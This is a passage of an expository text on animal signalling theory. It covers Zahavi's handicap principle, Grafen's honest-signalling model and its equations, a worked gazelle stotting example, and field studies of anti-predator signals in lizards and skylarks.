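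In a 1978 essay, Dawkins and Krebs described signals as manipulation, which called the honesty of signals into question. In *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, Grafen (1990) recounts one of their examples, the anglerfish, which attracts prey with a lure that resembles a worm and eats those that respond. If this is typical of signals, it makes little sense to ask what keeps them honest.

Zahavi (1977), in *The Cost of Honesty*, answered the two mathematical papers in under three pages. He argued that his critics had treated handicaps as fixed burdens, although many animals adjust them to their condition. For example, young or weak deer often grow small antlers or none. A handicap in proportion to an animal's quality would do it little harm, but one that was too large would harm it badly and leave it with fewer descendants. He added that a handicap of the same size probably does less harm to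 high-quality animals.

He also sketched a genetic example. Suppose one genotype in a population produces animals that live long enough to mate but fail to reproduce. A marker kills any animal of this genotype but only slightly lowers the survival of the others. A living animal that carries the marker therefore cannot have this genotype, and it has shown this at little risk to its survival.

In his 1975 paper, Zahavi treated waste itself as the proof of quality. By 1977, he was describing animals that take on as large a handicap as they can bear, which depends on their quality. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, treat the 1977 version as a separate hypothesis, though Zahavi presented it as further remarks on the same principle.

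### What stotting would have to cost

Maynard Smith's assumption of equal costs undermines honest signalling even more in the invented gazelle herd than in Spence's job market. Suppose that predators chase only the gazelles that don't stot, and that each stot has a fixed cost, measured as a share of the gazelle's life. A fast gazelle that doesn't stot survives an encounter with a predator with probability 0.9, and a slow one with probability 0.4.

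| Price of stotting | Gazelle | Survival if it doesn't stot | Survival if it stots | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fast | 0.90 | 1.00 | Stot |
| Nothing | Slow | 0.40 | 1.00 | Stot |
| 0.3 for both | Fast | 0.90 | 0.70 | Don't stot |
| 0.3 for both | Slow | 0.40 | 0.70 | Stot |
| 0.05 for fast, 0.7 for slow | Fast | 0.90 | 0.95 | Stot |
| 0.05 for fast, 0.7 for slow | Slow | 0.40 | 0.30 | Don't stot |

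If stotting costs slow and fast gazelles 0.3 of a life each, only the slow ones gain by it, because avoiding a chase is worth 0.6 of a life to them and only 0.1 to fast gazelles. Predators would then do best to chase the gazelles that stot, and stotting would disappear. Changing the cost doesn't make stotting a reliable sign of speed as long as the cost is the same for both types. Below 0.1 both would stot, between 0.1 and 0.6 only the slow would, and above 0.6 neither would.

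If stotting costs fast gazelles 0.05 and slow ones 0.7, only the fast ones stot. Predators gain by sparing gazelles that stot and chasing those that don't, so this is a separating equilibrium. It requires the cost to be below 0.1 for a fast gazelle and above 0.6 for a slow one. Stotting could therefore cost a fast gazelle nothing, a possibility that later models explored.

For stotting to be a reliable signal, slow gazelles must lose more than six times as much by it as fast ones do, because they have six times as much to gain. If a fast gazelle lost 0.05 and a slow one 0.2, the slow one would lose four times as much and still come out 0.4 ahead. In Spence's market both kinds of worker gain the same wage increase, so it is enough for schooling to cost less productive workers more by any amount, provided that applicants can buy it in suitable amounts.

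Gazelles can also vary how much they stot. Suppose one bout of leaping costs a fast gazelle 0.05 and a slow one 0.7, and the cost rises in proportion to the number of bouts. Predators could then demand anything from about 0.86 to 2 bouts. Slow gazelles would also stot if predators demanded less, and fast ones would stop if they demanded more. As with schooling, demanding more than the minimum in this range only adds waste.

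The herd does better from signalling than Spence's workers do when half the workers are more able. Less able workers lose the average wage once employers can identify them, but slow gazelles lose nothing, because predators chased them even when they couldn't tell slow gazelles from fast ones. If signalling takes 0.05 of a life from each fast gazelle, each still ends up 0.05 of a life better off.

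But in this example, a slow gazelle that leaps has a 0.7 chance of dying even if the predator walks away, and it's hard to see what would kill so many. It is more plausible that leaping reduces a gazelle's chance of survival only if a chase follows, but that assumption changes the arithmetic.

### The general rule

A signal that can vary in strength stays honest only if the ratio of marginal cost to marginal benefit is lower for better senders. Marginal cost and marginal benefit are the added cost and benefit of signalling slightly more.

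In the herd, signalling has a cost of 0.05 and a benefit of 0.1 for a fast gazelle, a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.5. For a slow gazelle, the cost is 0.7 and the benefit is 0.6, a ratio of about 1.2. If the cost is 0.3 for both, the ratio is 3 for the fast gazelle and 0.5 for the slow one, so signalling favours the slow gazelle instead of the fast one.

Grafen expressed the rule through a fitness function, w(a, p, q). Here q is the sender's true quality, a is how much it advertises, and p is the receiver's estimate of its quality. More advertising lowers fitness if the estimate stays the same, and a higher estimate raises it. Writing w_a and w_p for the rates at which fitness changes with a and p, the quantity

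−w_a / w_p

is the improvement in the receiver's estimate that would just pay for one more unit of advertising. It must fall as q rises. Grafen left out the minus sign, so in his version the ratio is negative and has to increase with quality, which means the same thing.

### Grafen's example

Grafen illustrated the model with males that advertise to females. Females cannot see a male's quality, but they can see how much he advertises. A male's strategy is a rule, A(q), that sets his advertising for each level of quality, and a female's strategy is a rule, P(a), that turns the advertising she sees into an estimate. In the example, a male's fitness is

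w = p^r × q^a

A male's quality, q, is a number between 0 and 1, and q^a is his chance of surviving to mate. The other factor, p^r, is proportional to the number of mates he gets if he survives. The constant r measures how choosy females are, roughly as if each female picked the best of r + 1 randomly chosen males.

Each additional unit of advertising multiplies a male's chance of survival by his quality, q. A male with a quality of 0.8 keeps 80% of his previous chance, and a male with a quality of 0.4 keeps 40%. If females raise their estimate of both males' quality equally, each male's number of mates grows by the same factor. The better male therefore gives up a smaller share of his chance of survival for the same proportional gain in mates, as the rule requires.

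To find the equilibrium, it helps to take logarithms, which turns the product into a sum:

ln w = r ln p + a ln q

Females use the rule P(a), so a male of quality q chooses a to make r ln P(a) + a ln q as large as possible. At the best level, a small change in advertising makes no difference to his fitness. Writing P′(a) for the slope of the females' rule, this means

r P′(a) / P(a) + ln q = 0

At an honest equilibrium females estimate correctly, so P(a) = q. Replacing q in the last equation gives a condition on the females' rule alone:

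r P′(a) / P(a) = −ln P(a)

The left side is r times the slope of ln P(a), so ln P(a) changes at a rate of −1/r times its own value. A quantity that behaves in this way decays exponentially. It must start from the worst male, whose quality is q0. Females will recognise him as the worst in any case, so he has no reason to advertise above the minimum, a0. The solution is

ln P(a) = ln q0 × e^(−(a − a0)/r)

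Setting P(a) equal to q and solving for a gives the males' rule:

A(q) = a0 − r ln(ln q / ln q0)

For a0 = 2, q0 = 0.2, r = 3 and q = 0.4, ln q is −0.916 and ln q0 is −1.609. Their ratio is 0.569, whose logarithm is −0.563, so

A(0.4) = 2 + 3 × 0.563 = 3.69

Grafen himself set the minimum at 1, which gives 2.69.

This male cannot do better by advertising less or more. If he cut his advertising to 3, females would estimate his quality at 0.32, and his fitness would fall by about 8%. If he raised it to 4.5, they would estimate his quality at 0.50, but his chance of surviving would drop so much that his fitness would fall by about 9%.

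| Quality, q | Advertising at equilibrium | Chance of survival at the minimum, a = 2 | Chance of survival at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.00 | 4% | 4% |
| 0.4 | 3.69 | 16% | 3.4% |
| 0.6 | 5.44 | 36% | 6.2% |
| 0.8 | 7.93 | 64% | 17% |

In Grafen's model, every male except the worst gives up most of his chance of surviving to advertise, but the best males still advertise the most and survive the most. Grafen warned that researchers should not expect animals with larger handicaps to do worse, because those animals are better to begin with. FitzGibbon and Fanshawe's finding that the gazelles that escaped had stotted more is therefore no evidence that stotting is a small handicap. To measure the handicap, a researcher would have to make some animals signal more or less than they otherwise would.

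Choosier females make males advertise more. Raising r from 3 to 4 raises the advertising level of a male of quality 0.4 from 3.69 to 4.25. The quality of the worst male, q0, also matters, which Grafen found more surprising. If q0 is 0.01 instead of 0.2, the same male advertises at 6.84. Each male must advertise enough that the male just below him would not gain by copying him, so adding males of lower quality at the bottom raises the advertising of all the males above them.

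Grafen also addressed the old objection that a male's handicap harms the female who chooses him. He changed the model so that a female benefits only from the survival chances a male has left after advertising. Males advertise less in this version, but better males still advertise more and females still estimate male quality correctly. With the same numbers, the male with a quality of 0.4 advertises at a level of 3.05.

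### What Grafen proved

The example is a special case of two general results that do not depend on the formula p^r × q^a. The first is that an honest equilibrium exists if advertising is costly, if a male benefits when females estimate his quality to be higher, and if the ratio of marginal cost to marginal benefit falls with quality. At this equilibrium, better males advertise more, females estimate every male's quality correctly, and better males still have higher fitness.

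The equilibrium is stable because a male does worse if he advertises more or less than it prescribes. Suppose he advertises too little, so that females take him for a slightly worse male. The females' rule rewards extra advertising just enough to make that worse male indifferent to advertising more. The same increase harms our male less, so he gains by advertising more until females rate him correctly. Beyond that point, the reward is enough only for males who are harmed less by advertising than he is, so he loses by advertising more.

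The second result, which Grafen considered more important, is the converse of the first. He assumed that a signalling system is already at equilibrium, that senders benefit from a higher estimate of their quality, and that better senders signal more. He then proved that the signal must be honest and costly, and that the ratio of marginal cost to marginal benefit must be higher for worse senders, at least near the levels of signalling they actually use.

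Grafen thought the argument was simple enough to make without mathematics. If receivers misread the signal, they would gain by reading it differently, so at equilibrium they must read it correctly. A sender would benefit if receivers overestimated its quality. Since it doesn't signal more, doing so must cost at least as much as the sender would gain. But a better sender does signal more, so the extra signalling must cost it less relative to the benefit.

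The proofs assume that quality varies continuously, with no gaps. They also assume that receivers see the signal perfectly and have no other information about quality, and that senders know their own quality. For Grafen, "knowing" meant only that natural selection could make the amount of signalling depend on quality. He also considered only one-dimensional signals, such as tail length, but not tail length and breadth together.

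Grafen's model covers what he called persuasive signals, in which the sender always benefits from a higher estimate by the receiver. It doesn't cover cases in which both sides benefit from accuracy. Worker honeybees that share a mother and a father, for example, have no conflict of interest when they tell each other where food is. Grafen expected such signals to be clear and cheap.

Another limitation was that receivers in the model only form estimates. Grafen credited other researchers, including the game theorist Reinhard Selten, with pointing out that the model leaves out what females do with the information. If advertising kills many males, for instance, females may meet fewer of them and have to be less choosy, which changes how useful a good estimate is. Grafen addressed this in a companion paper with a more complete model of mate choice, and he expected other applications to need the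 same treatment.

Grafen's model also allows some of the cheating that Dawkins and Krebs had emphasised. Suppose some males lose less by advertising than other males of the same quality. They will advertise more, and females will overrate them. The system survives as long as there aren't too many of these males. In the gazelle herd, a slow gazelle that lost only 0.05 by stotting would gain 0.55 overall. Predators would still do best to spare every gazelle that stotted, as long as fewer than two thirds of the slow gazelles had this ability.

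Grafen classed the anglerfish's lure differently, as manipulation, which benefits only one side. The lure imitates a worm, but worms didn't evolve their appearance to help fish find them, so the anglerfish isn't exploiting a signal. He reserved the word "signal" for cases in which both sides gain on average.

### Why biologists accepted the handicap principle

Grafen concluded that his results vindicated Zahavi's main claims. Penn and Számadó write that the handicap principle was very controversial before Grafen's model and widely accepted afterwards, though they argue that he misinterpreted the model. Maynard Smith was among those who changed their minds. He said in an interview with Web of Stories that much of the mathematics was beyond him, but that the model had made him take Zahavi's idea seriously.

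He picked out unequal costs as the crucial difference from his own model. He compared a signalling male to a young man buying his girlfriend a ring from a jeweller who charges poorer customers more for the same ring. That pricing would be odd in a jeweller's, but the same effort may well be less costly for a strong animal than for a weak one.

The case that Grafen vindicated Zahavi is strongest for the 1977 paper, in which Zahavi said that better animals are probably less burdened by their handicaps and adjust them to their condition. Both ideas are central to Grafen's model. The case is weaker for the idea that a handicap is a test a male either survives or doesn't. Grafen noted that males in earlier models of this idea advertised regardless of their quality, and that his own model would produce no advertising if males behaved this way. He believed that Zahavi mainly meant handicaps as a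 strategic choice, but acknowledged that Zahavi's papers also supported other readings.

Spence had already identified the need for unequal costs in 1973. Grafen cited him as the founder of signalling theory in economics, but compared his own model more closely with a later one by John Riley, in which sellers of better goods advertise more and charge more. He thought each model was of little help in understanding the other, because Riley's buyers pay the sellers, whereas a peahen's losses don't benefit the peacock. Despite this difference, the condition that keeps low-quality senders from copying high-quality ones is much the same in both fields.

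### Grafen's antelope

Grafen suggested that the same mathematics could describe an antelope fleeing from a lion. The height of its jumps is the advertising, its athletic ability is the quality, and the lion uses her estimate of that ability to decide whether to chase it. Jumping slows the antelope down and is more dangerous for a less athletic animal, because the lion may attack anyway.

He also assumed that a more athletic antelope gains at least as much from a better estimate as a less athletic one. This is doubtful for prey, since slow animals have more to gain from discouraging a chase, as in the invented herd. Grafen's general result doesn't need this assumption because it depends only on the ratio of costs to benefits. But without it, the difference in cost has to outweigh the difference in benefit, so a slightly higher cost for weak animals is no longer enough.

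Grafen argued that this explanation of why antelopes stot is coherent, though he did not claim that it is correct. He argued that biologists should test it against the alternatives instead of dismissing it as absurd.

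## Models and tests of signals from prey to predator, 1993 to 2018

Grafen's antelope gives up part of its lead by jumping, but this matters only if the lion attacks. If lions spared every antelope that jumped high, a weak antelope could safely jump just as high. A peacock, by contrast, has to carry his tail whether or not it impresses a peahen. Prey in poor condition also have the most to gain from fooling a predator. From 1993 on, biologists and economists built models that included these complications, and field biologists looked for evidence in prey that are easier to study than gazelles.

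### Costs paid only in a chase

*A game-theoretic model of predator-prey signaling* (Vega-Redondo and Hasson, 1993) considers prey that differ in how well they evade pursuit and that use a costly signal to show it. *Alarm calls as costly signals of antipredator vigilance* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2001) explains that signalling in this model makes the prey easier to catch, but only for the predator that receives the signal, so the prey bears the cost only if that predator gives chase.

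Hasson (1997), in *Towards a General Theory of Biological Signaling*, described such signals as using up the quality they advertise. People who spend money to show that they are rich have less of it afterwards. Likewise, prey that let a predator come closer to show how well they can escape are less likely to escape.

*Honest signalling during prey–predator interactions in the lizard Anolis cristatellus* (Leal, 1999) lists predictions of this model and related ones. Signalling costs should be unequal, as Grafen's model requires, predators should judge prey by how intensely they signal, and a predator that attacks a strong signaller anyway should usually fail.

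A signal that costs weak prey more than strong prey isn't necessarily honest if the cost arises only when a predator chases them, as the invented herd shows. As before, half the gazelles are fast, and the predator catches 10% of the fast ones it chases and 60% of the slow ones. A meal is worth 10 to the predator, and a chase costs it 3. Suppose stotting raises a fast gazelle's risk of dying in a chase by 0.02, to 0.12, and a slow one's by 0.2, to 0.80. Stotting costs nothing if there is no chase.

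If the predator spared every gazelle that stotted, a slow gazelle could cut its risk from 0.6 to zero by stotting. The extra 0.2 would not matter, because no chase would follow. All the slow gazelles would then stot, and the predator would do better to chase stotters again. But if it chased every stotter, stotting would only add to a gazelle's risk, so none would stot.

A stable state exists between these extremes. Let c be the share of stotting gazelles that predators chase, and x the share of slow gazelles that stot. All the fast gazelles stot, so any gazelle that doesn't is slow, and predators always chase it.

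A slow gazelle has nothing to gain by switching if its risk is the same either way:

0.80 × c = 0.60, which gives c = 0.75

A predator has nothing to gain by switching if chasing a stotter returns exactly zero on average. To keep the first calculation simple, suppose the extra deaths don't feed this predator, as if some stotting gazelles fell to a different predator during the chase. A chase then still returns −2 for a fast gazelle and +3 for a slow one. For every fast gazelle that stots there are x slow ones, so

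−2 + 3x = 0, which gives x = 2/3

A fast gazelle must still prefer to stot. It does, because stotting lowers its risk slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12 × 0.75 = 0.09.

Two thirds of the slow gazelles therefore bluff, and predators chase three quarters of the gazelles that stot. Game theorists would call this a partly honest equilibrium, because stotting is still some evidence of speed, although predators believe it only some of the time. Three in five stotters are fast, compared with half of the whole herd.

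Predators gain nothing from this information. They average 0 from each stotter and 3 from each slow gazelle that doesn't stot. Those slow gazelles make up a sixth of the herd, so a predator averages 0.5 per gazelle met, the same as it would with no signal. This is because chasing a stotter is no better or worse than leaving it, so a predator could chase every gazelle and do equally well. Only the fast gazelles benefit from the signal, by 0.01 of a life per encounter.

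In a real chase, a gazelle that loses its head start is more likely to be caught and eaten. If the extra deaths feed the predator, its return from chasing a stotter is 0.12 × 10 − 3 = −1.8 when the gazelle is fast and 0.80 × 10 − 3 = +5 when it is slow. Predators now gain so much from chasing bluffers that they break even when only 36% of the slow gazelles bluff. They still have to chase 75% of stotters, since that figure depends only on the slow gazelles' risk.

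| Situation | Slow gazelles that stot | Stotters that predators chase | Predator's return per gazelle met | Fast gazelle's risk | Slow gazelle's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | None | – | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Bluffing, and the extra deaths don't feed the predator | 67% | 75% | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| Bluffing, and the extra deaths feed the predator | 36% | 75% | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
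| Slow gazelles cannot stot | None | None | 1.50 | 0 | 0.60 |

The predator now earns 0.96, but the improvement comes from gazelles that make themselves easier to catch. It would earn the same if it ignored stotting and chased every gazelle.

Making stotting riskier doesn't solve the problem. If stotting adds an amount a to a slow gazelle's risk of dying in a chase, predators must chase a share 0.6 / (0.6 + a) of stotters to discourage further bluffing. If a slow gazelle that stotted were certain to die in a chase, a would reach its maximum of 0.4, and predators would still have to chase 60% of stotters. As long as stotting harms gazelles only when a predator chases them, no added risk can keep the signal honest in this herd if predators trust it fully.

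### Other ways to make bluffing dangerous

If slow gazelles physically cannot perform the leap, they cannot bluff, however much they would gain by it. Predators can then trust every stot, so their return rises to the full 1.5 per gazelle. Fast gazelles are never in danger. An index therefore works much better here than a risk that depends on the chase.

The limit does not have to apply to every slow gazelle. If 30% of them can leap as well as the fast ones, all of these will bluff, but predators will still do best to spare every gazelle that stots. They will chase the other 70% of slow gazelles and average 1.05 per gazelle met.

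Predators may also differ in how willing they are to chase. Suppose that 80% are so hungry that even a fast gazelle is worth chasing, while the rest chase only if they expect to gain under the original numbers. A slow gazelle that stots now has a risk of 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.64, compared with 0.60 if it doesn't. Because most predators ignore stotting, no slow gazelle bluffs, and the less hungry predators can trust the signal completely. A fast gazelle still gains a little by stotting, since its risk falls from 0.10 to 0.096.

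This works only if between 75% and about 83% of predators are that hungry. If fewer are, slow gazelles start to bluff, and if more are, stotting isn't worth the added risk even for fast gazelles.

Hasson described another kind of signal, the amplifier, which makes existing differences easier to see. His example was the contour lines at the edges of a bird's feathers, which make wear more visible. These lines help a bird with good feathers and harm one with bad feathers. Stotting would be an amplifier if leaping on stiff legs exposed a weak joint or an uneven landing. In the herd, if predators recognised more than 75% of bluffers as slow, slow gazelles would do worse by bluffing. Fast gazelles would do better than if predators chased at random, because predators could spare all the fast ones.

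*The Adaptive Significance of Tail-Flagging*, a study of European rabbits, attributes the honesty of signals of ability to the energy they use or to a "probing cost", the harm a signaller suffers when a receiver tests it. In the herd, a slow gazelle that stotted would face a risk of only 0.08 if the predator tested one stotter in ten, so predators might have to test more often if nothing else stopped slow animals from bluffing.

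### Signals that the prey has seen the predator

*Advertising elusiveness* (Ruxton, Allen and colleagues, 2018) reserves the term "pursuit deterrent" for signals of speed or strength, although other biologists also use it for signals that the prey has seen the predator. Bergstrom and Lachmann's model shows that these signals of detection, or awareness, can be honest for a different reason.

The model is called the watchful babbler game, after a bird that Amotz and Avishag Zahavi had described. When a babbler spots a raptor, it barks loudly. The rest of the flock often joins it at the top of a tree, and they all keep calling. If the birds only wanted to warn each other, a much softer call would do, and they could stop once the whole flock had gathered. The Zahavis thought the babblers were telling the raptor that they had seen it. A babbler that called from the treetop without having seen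 a raptor would risk exposing itself to one it had missed.

Bergstrom and Lachmann considered a single bird with no companions to warn. The bird glimpses something overhead that may be a predator and decides whether to call. If a predator is present, it then decides whether to attack. Calling carries a risk, c, of attracting some other predator, whether or not the intended predator attacks. The call doesn't make the bird any easier for the intended predator to catch.

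The bird's risk if it stays silent is the chance that a predator is there, p, multiplied by the chance that the predator would catch it, t. If a call always prevents an attack, the bird should call when

c < p × t

A predator should chase only birds that don't call if a chase costs more than the predator can expect to gain from a bird that calls, but less than it can expect to gain from one that doesn't.

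Suppose again that a cheetah catches 60% of the gazelles that haven't noticed it and 10% of those that have. One gazelle has seen a shape in the grass and is 90% sure it is a cheetah. Another has seen only the grass moving, and there is a 5% chance that a cheetah is there.

| What the gazelle has seen | Chance that a cheetah is there | Chance that the cheetah would catch it | Risk if it doesn't signal |
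|---|---|---|---|
| A shape in the grass | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Moving grass | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

If signalling costs 0.05, only the gazelle that has seen the shape will signal. The cheetah should leave it alone and chase gazelles that don't signal. The signal is honest even though it would cost both gazelles the same. When gazelles were advertising speed, equal costs made the signal unreliable because slow gazelles gained the most from deceiving the predator. A gazelle that hasn't noticed a cheetah would also gain a lot by deceiving it, but has little reason to think a cheetah is there.

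Bergstrom and Lachmann derived two conditions for this kind of honest signalling. Prey that feel more threatened must be more likely to have a predator nearby, and they must be harder to catch if it attacks. The second condition fails, for example, for prey that cannot move, since noticing the predator does not help them escape.

The prey's signal still has to be costly. All prey would like to seem more alert than they are, so if calling had no cost, they would call constantly and predators would ignore the calls.

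The model predicts that more prey will signal where predators are common. If cheetahs became more common and the chance that one was behind the moving grass rose from 5% to 10%, the risk to the second gazelle would double to 0.06, and it would signal too. The signal would then have to cost more than 0.06 to separate the two gazelles.

It also predicts that signals can be less costly when predators lose more from a failed chase. Such predators will heed a signal even if some of the prey that give it have noticed very little, so prey can signal on weak evidence.

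A third prediction could help distinguish signals to predators from warnings to relatives. Prey that see a predator very early may be so hard to catch that they gain too little from signalling. Suppose a gazelle is certain a cheetah is present, but the cheetah is so far away that it would catch the gazelle only 3% of the time. The risk of 0.03 is below the signalling cost of 0.05, so the gazelle should leave without signalling. If the signal were a warning to relatives, seeing the cheetah early would not be a reason to withhold it.

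Signalling can also leave prey worse off. If a chase cost the cheetah 4 instead of 3, and half the gazelles it met had noticed it, the cheetah would lose an average of 0.5 per chase. Without information, it wouldn't hunt these gazelles at all. Once the alert ones signal, it can pick out the rest and gain 2 from each chase. No gazelle benefits, since the alert ones bear the cost of signalling to prevent chases that would not otherwise have happened. But the cheetah would chase an alert gazelle that stopped signalling, because it would look like one that had noticed nothing.

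Bergstrom and Lachmann suggest two ways prey could end up in this trap. Prey might signal to deter predators that would otherwise attack, such as hawks, and be unable to tell them from others, such as eagles, that attack only prey that don't signal. Or signalling might evolve while it helps the prey, and persist after another source of food makes hunting without the information from signals a poor use of the predator's time.

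Some behaviour fits the idea that prey signal when they only suspect a predator is present. *Outstanding issues in the study of antipredator defenses* describes how California ground squirrels wave their tails where they have recently met snakes, even when no snake is there. They wave them more when they detect a rattlesnake. In the model's terms, a recent encounter raises the chance that a snake is present, and the drawbacks of a tail wave are probably small enough for that chance to justify it.

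Broom and Ruxton (2012), in *Perceptual advertisement by the prey of stalking or ambushing predators*, extended the theory to signals of different intensities. They found no stable state in which a signal's intensity showed how confident the prey was that a predator was nearby. Prey either didn't signal or signalled at one fixed level, which wasn't always the least costly available. Prey that needed more certainty before signalling used costlier signals. Bergstrom and Lachmann had thought prey might use several signals if predators had some information of their own.

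The model also included signals that prey cannot give without good evidence that a predator is nearby, such as staring straight at it. A gazelle that doesn't know where the cheetah is cannot do this except by luck. In some circumstances the prey used only the unfakable signal, but in others less costly signals remained stable even though an unfakable one was available.

### Prey with a neighbour

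Most of these models concern one predator and one prey animal, so the predator must either chase that animal or go without. Ramesh and Mitchell (2017), in *Evolution of signaling behavior in predator-prey interactions using game theory*, modelled two prey animals and one predator that can move between patches. When prey detect the predator, they signal with some probability, and the predator then attacks with some probability. A signal works by making the signaller's patch less valuable to the predator than the alternative.

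By Hubel and colleagues' energy figures for wild dogs, even chasing a fast gazelle gains a dog 0.86 on average, but chasing a slow one would gain it 5.86. A signal could therefore lead a dog to move on as long as the journey used less than 5, or half a meal. Ramesh and Mitchell likewise found that predators are more likely to attack signallers when travel between patches takes longer.

When signalling had a low cost, the model had an equilibrium in which prey didn't signal and the predator always attacked. Intermediate costs produced mixed strategies, in which prey signal only some of the time. Prey that detected a predator were more likely to signal if predators were hard to detect. This makes sense if the prey in the other patch probably hasn't noticed the predator, which then has a good reason to go there instead.

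Ramesh and Mitchell also tested whether their equilibria were dynamically stable, meaning that populations would return to them after a disturbance. They point out that earlier work had found signalling equilibria without showing that they were stable. In the bluffing herd, for example, predators and gazelles might keep overshooting the balance between trust and bluffing instead of settling at it.

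### Push-ups and endurance in lizards

Leal tested whether the signals that *Anolis cristatellus* gives to predators show its ability to escape. This Puerto Rican lizard lives on tree trunks near the ground and does push-ups, bending and straightening its legs, both in social encounters and when a snake approaches. In earlier laboratory work, Leal and Rodríguez-Robles had found that snakes stopped approaching when lizards signalled, and that they attacked signalling lizards less often than non-signalling ones.

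Leal tested 21 adult males in the forest. He watched each for five minutes, and then an assistant used transparent fishing line to pull a stuffed snake towards the lizard's tree at about 6 centimetres per second. Leal counted the lizard's push-ups for another five minutes. He then caught it and measured its endurance in the laboratory, on a circular track 3.1 metres around. He tapped the lizard's tail to keep it running and ended the trial when it ignored five taps in a row. Each lizard ran twice, a day apart, and he used the longer time for his main analysis.

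The lizards did more push-ups with the snake present than before. Those that did more push-ups with the snake present also tended to run longer, with a rank correlation of 0.49 (0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings). Averaging the two runs gave almost the same result. Push-ups done before the snake appeared hardly correlated with endurance (0.10). Body size was related neither to endurance nor to the number of push-ups, so a snake could not have judged a lizard's endurance from its size.

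Endurance matters because these lizards often escape after the snake has caught them. In the earlier experiments, 19% got away at the moment of attack and 37% broke free from the snake's grip by struggling and biting, sometimes after many minutes.

Leal's study is stronger than the gazelle observations in that he measured endurance separately from the encounter, so a lizard couldn't appear fit merely because it was already escaping, and he gave every lizard much the same threat. But he tested only 21 lizards, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.75. The running test also depended on the lizard's willingness to keep going when tapped, so bolder lizards may have both displayed more and run longer. And because he used a stuffed snake, he couldn't test whether real snakes respond to the number of push-ups.

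Leal suggested that displaying uses energy that the lizard may need to flee. Since snakes sometimes attack lizards that have signalled, a weak lizard that tired itself out by displaying could be caught. This cost is partly conditional, as in the bluffing herd, but the lizard spends the energy even if no attack follows.

Weak lizards may also have a better option than bluffing. Three of the 21 never signalled and stayed still throughout, and all three had less endurance than the average signaller. The species is well camouflaged, so a lizard that doesn't move may escape notice. But three animals are weak evidence, because all three would fall in the lower half about one time in eight even if endurance made no difference.

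In the gazelle example, hiding could help keep stotting honest. If a gazelle that stayed still escaped notice half the time, a slow one's risk without stotting would fall from 0.6 to 0.3. Predators would then have to chase only 37.5% of stotters, instead of 75%, to discourage more bluffing. Hiding would not keep stotting honest if predators trusted every stotter, because a bluffer would then face no risk.

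### Skylarks that sing while a falcon chases them

Over three winters on a Scottish estuary, Cresswell (1994, *Song as a pursuit-deterrent signal*) recorded how skylarks responded to attacks by merlins (small falcons). Some skylarks sang while a merlin chased them. Merlins spent longer chasing skylarks that sang poorly or not at all than those that sang well. They were most likely to catch silent birds, then poor singers, then birds that sang well.

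Merlins chose their targets before any skylark sang, so song couldn't have affected which bird they attacked, although it could have affected how long they chased it. In the wild dog hunts, by contrast, the dogs' choice of target was hard to separate from the gazelles' stotting.

The cost also depends on when the prey signals. A gazelle that stots at a distance may never have to run, but a singing skylark is already trying to escape, so any loss of speed or breath endangers it before the merlin can give up. Suppose that a weak bird has a 0.2 chance of dying in the opening stage of a chase and, if it survives, a 0.5 chance of dying in the rest. Its total risk is 0.6. If singing always made the merlin give up after the opening stage, the weak bird would gain by singing unless this raised its opening risk above 0.6. Such a cost could keep a fully trusted signal honest, unlike the gazelle's conditional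 cost, but singing would have to more than triple the opening risk. It seems more likely that the signal is honest because a weak bird cannot sing well while fleeing.

Merlins might still be responding to something other than song, since a skylark that sings well probably also flies well, and a merlin may give up because the skylark is pulling away. Cresswell found that a skylark's best way to escape seemed to depend on its condition, as shown by its singing. Singers were more likely to escape by flying, while silent birds probably did better by staying on the ground or finding cover. As with stotting, only an experiment that changes the signal without changing the escape could show whether the predator is responding to the signal.

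The lizard and skylark studies support the view that some prey signals show how well the prey can escape. Leal measured that ability directly in lizards, and Cresswell recorded how long real predators chased skylarks. Neither study establishes whether weaker animals were unable to match the signals of stronger ones or found it too dangerous to do so.

### Why honesty can outlast the arms race

Krebs and Dawkins expected a conflict of interest to produce ever more manipulative senders and more sceptical receivers. Noble's *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication* used game theory and simulations to study signalling with and without such a conflict. His models suggest that signalling evolves only if it benefits both parties. Predators and fast gazelles meet that condition. Slow gazelles don't, and they can use the signal only as long as fast gazelles make it reliable enough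 for predators to believe.

Predators' scepticism can also preserve a signal. When more than two thirds of the slow gazelles bluff by stotting, predators gain by chasing more stotters. Once they chase more than 75% of stotters, bluffing becomes more dangerous than not stotting, so fewer slow gazelles bluff. Stotting then becomes a better guide to speed, and predators gain by sparing more stotters again. This correction doesn't happen with a free signal, because bluffing never becomes dangerous.

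The race over speed need not destroy the signal either. McLean and colleagues found that predators' success often settles at a stable rate while both species keep getting faster. If predators still catch 10% of fast gazelles and 60% of slow ones, the signal keeps its value however fast the gazelles are, because some are worth chasing and others aren't. If a meal is worth 10 and a chase uses up 3, a chase is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 30%. The signal would lose its value if predators improved until they caught 35% of fast gazelles, since every gazelle would then be worth chasing, or if gazelles improved until predators caught only 25% of slow ones, since none would be.

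If predators lost less by chasing prey, the effect would be the same as if they were better hunters. Ruxton and colleagues say that these signals can work only if predators lose something by attacking.

The signal would also fail if stotting became too safe for slow gazelles. As with a fixed cost, stotting must add more than six times as much risk for them as for fast gazelles. If it added 0.02 to the risk for fast gazelles and only 0.1 for slow ones, predators would have to chase 86% of stotters to stop more slow gazelles from bluffing. Fast gazelles would then face a risk of 0.103 if they stotted and 0.10 if they didn't, so they would stop stotting.

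Even with the original numbers, fast gazelles stop stotting if predators chase more than about 83% of stotters. Predators have to chase at least 75% to deter bluffing, so the margin is narrow. If a drought made predators hungrier, they could chase more than about 83%, and stotting would no longer benefit any gazelle.

In a very healthy herd, stotting could continue even after it became uninformative. If fewer than 40% of the gazelles were slow, predators would lose on the average chase even if every slow gazelle stotted. They could therefore spare all stotters, and any slow gazelle able to leap could bluff safely. As long as a few gazelles were too sick to leap, predators would gain by chasing those that didn't stot, so the rest would have to keep stotting.

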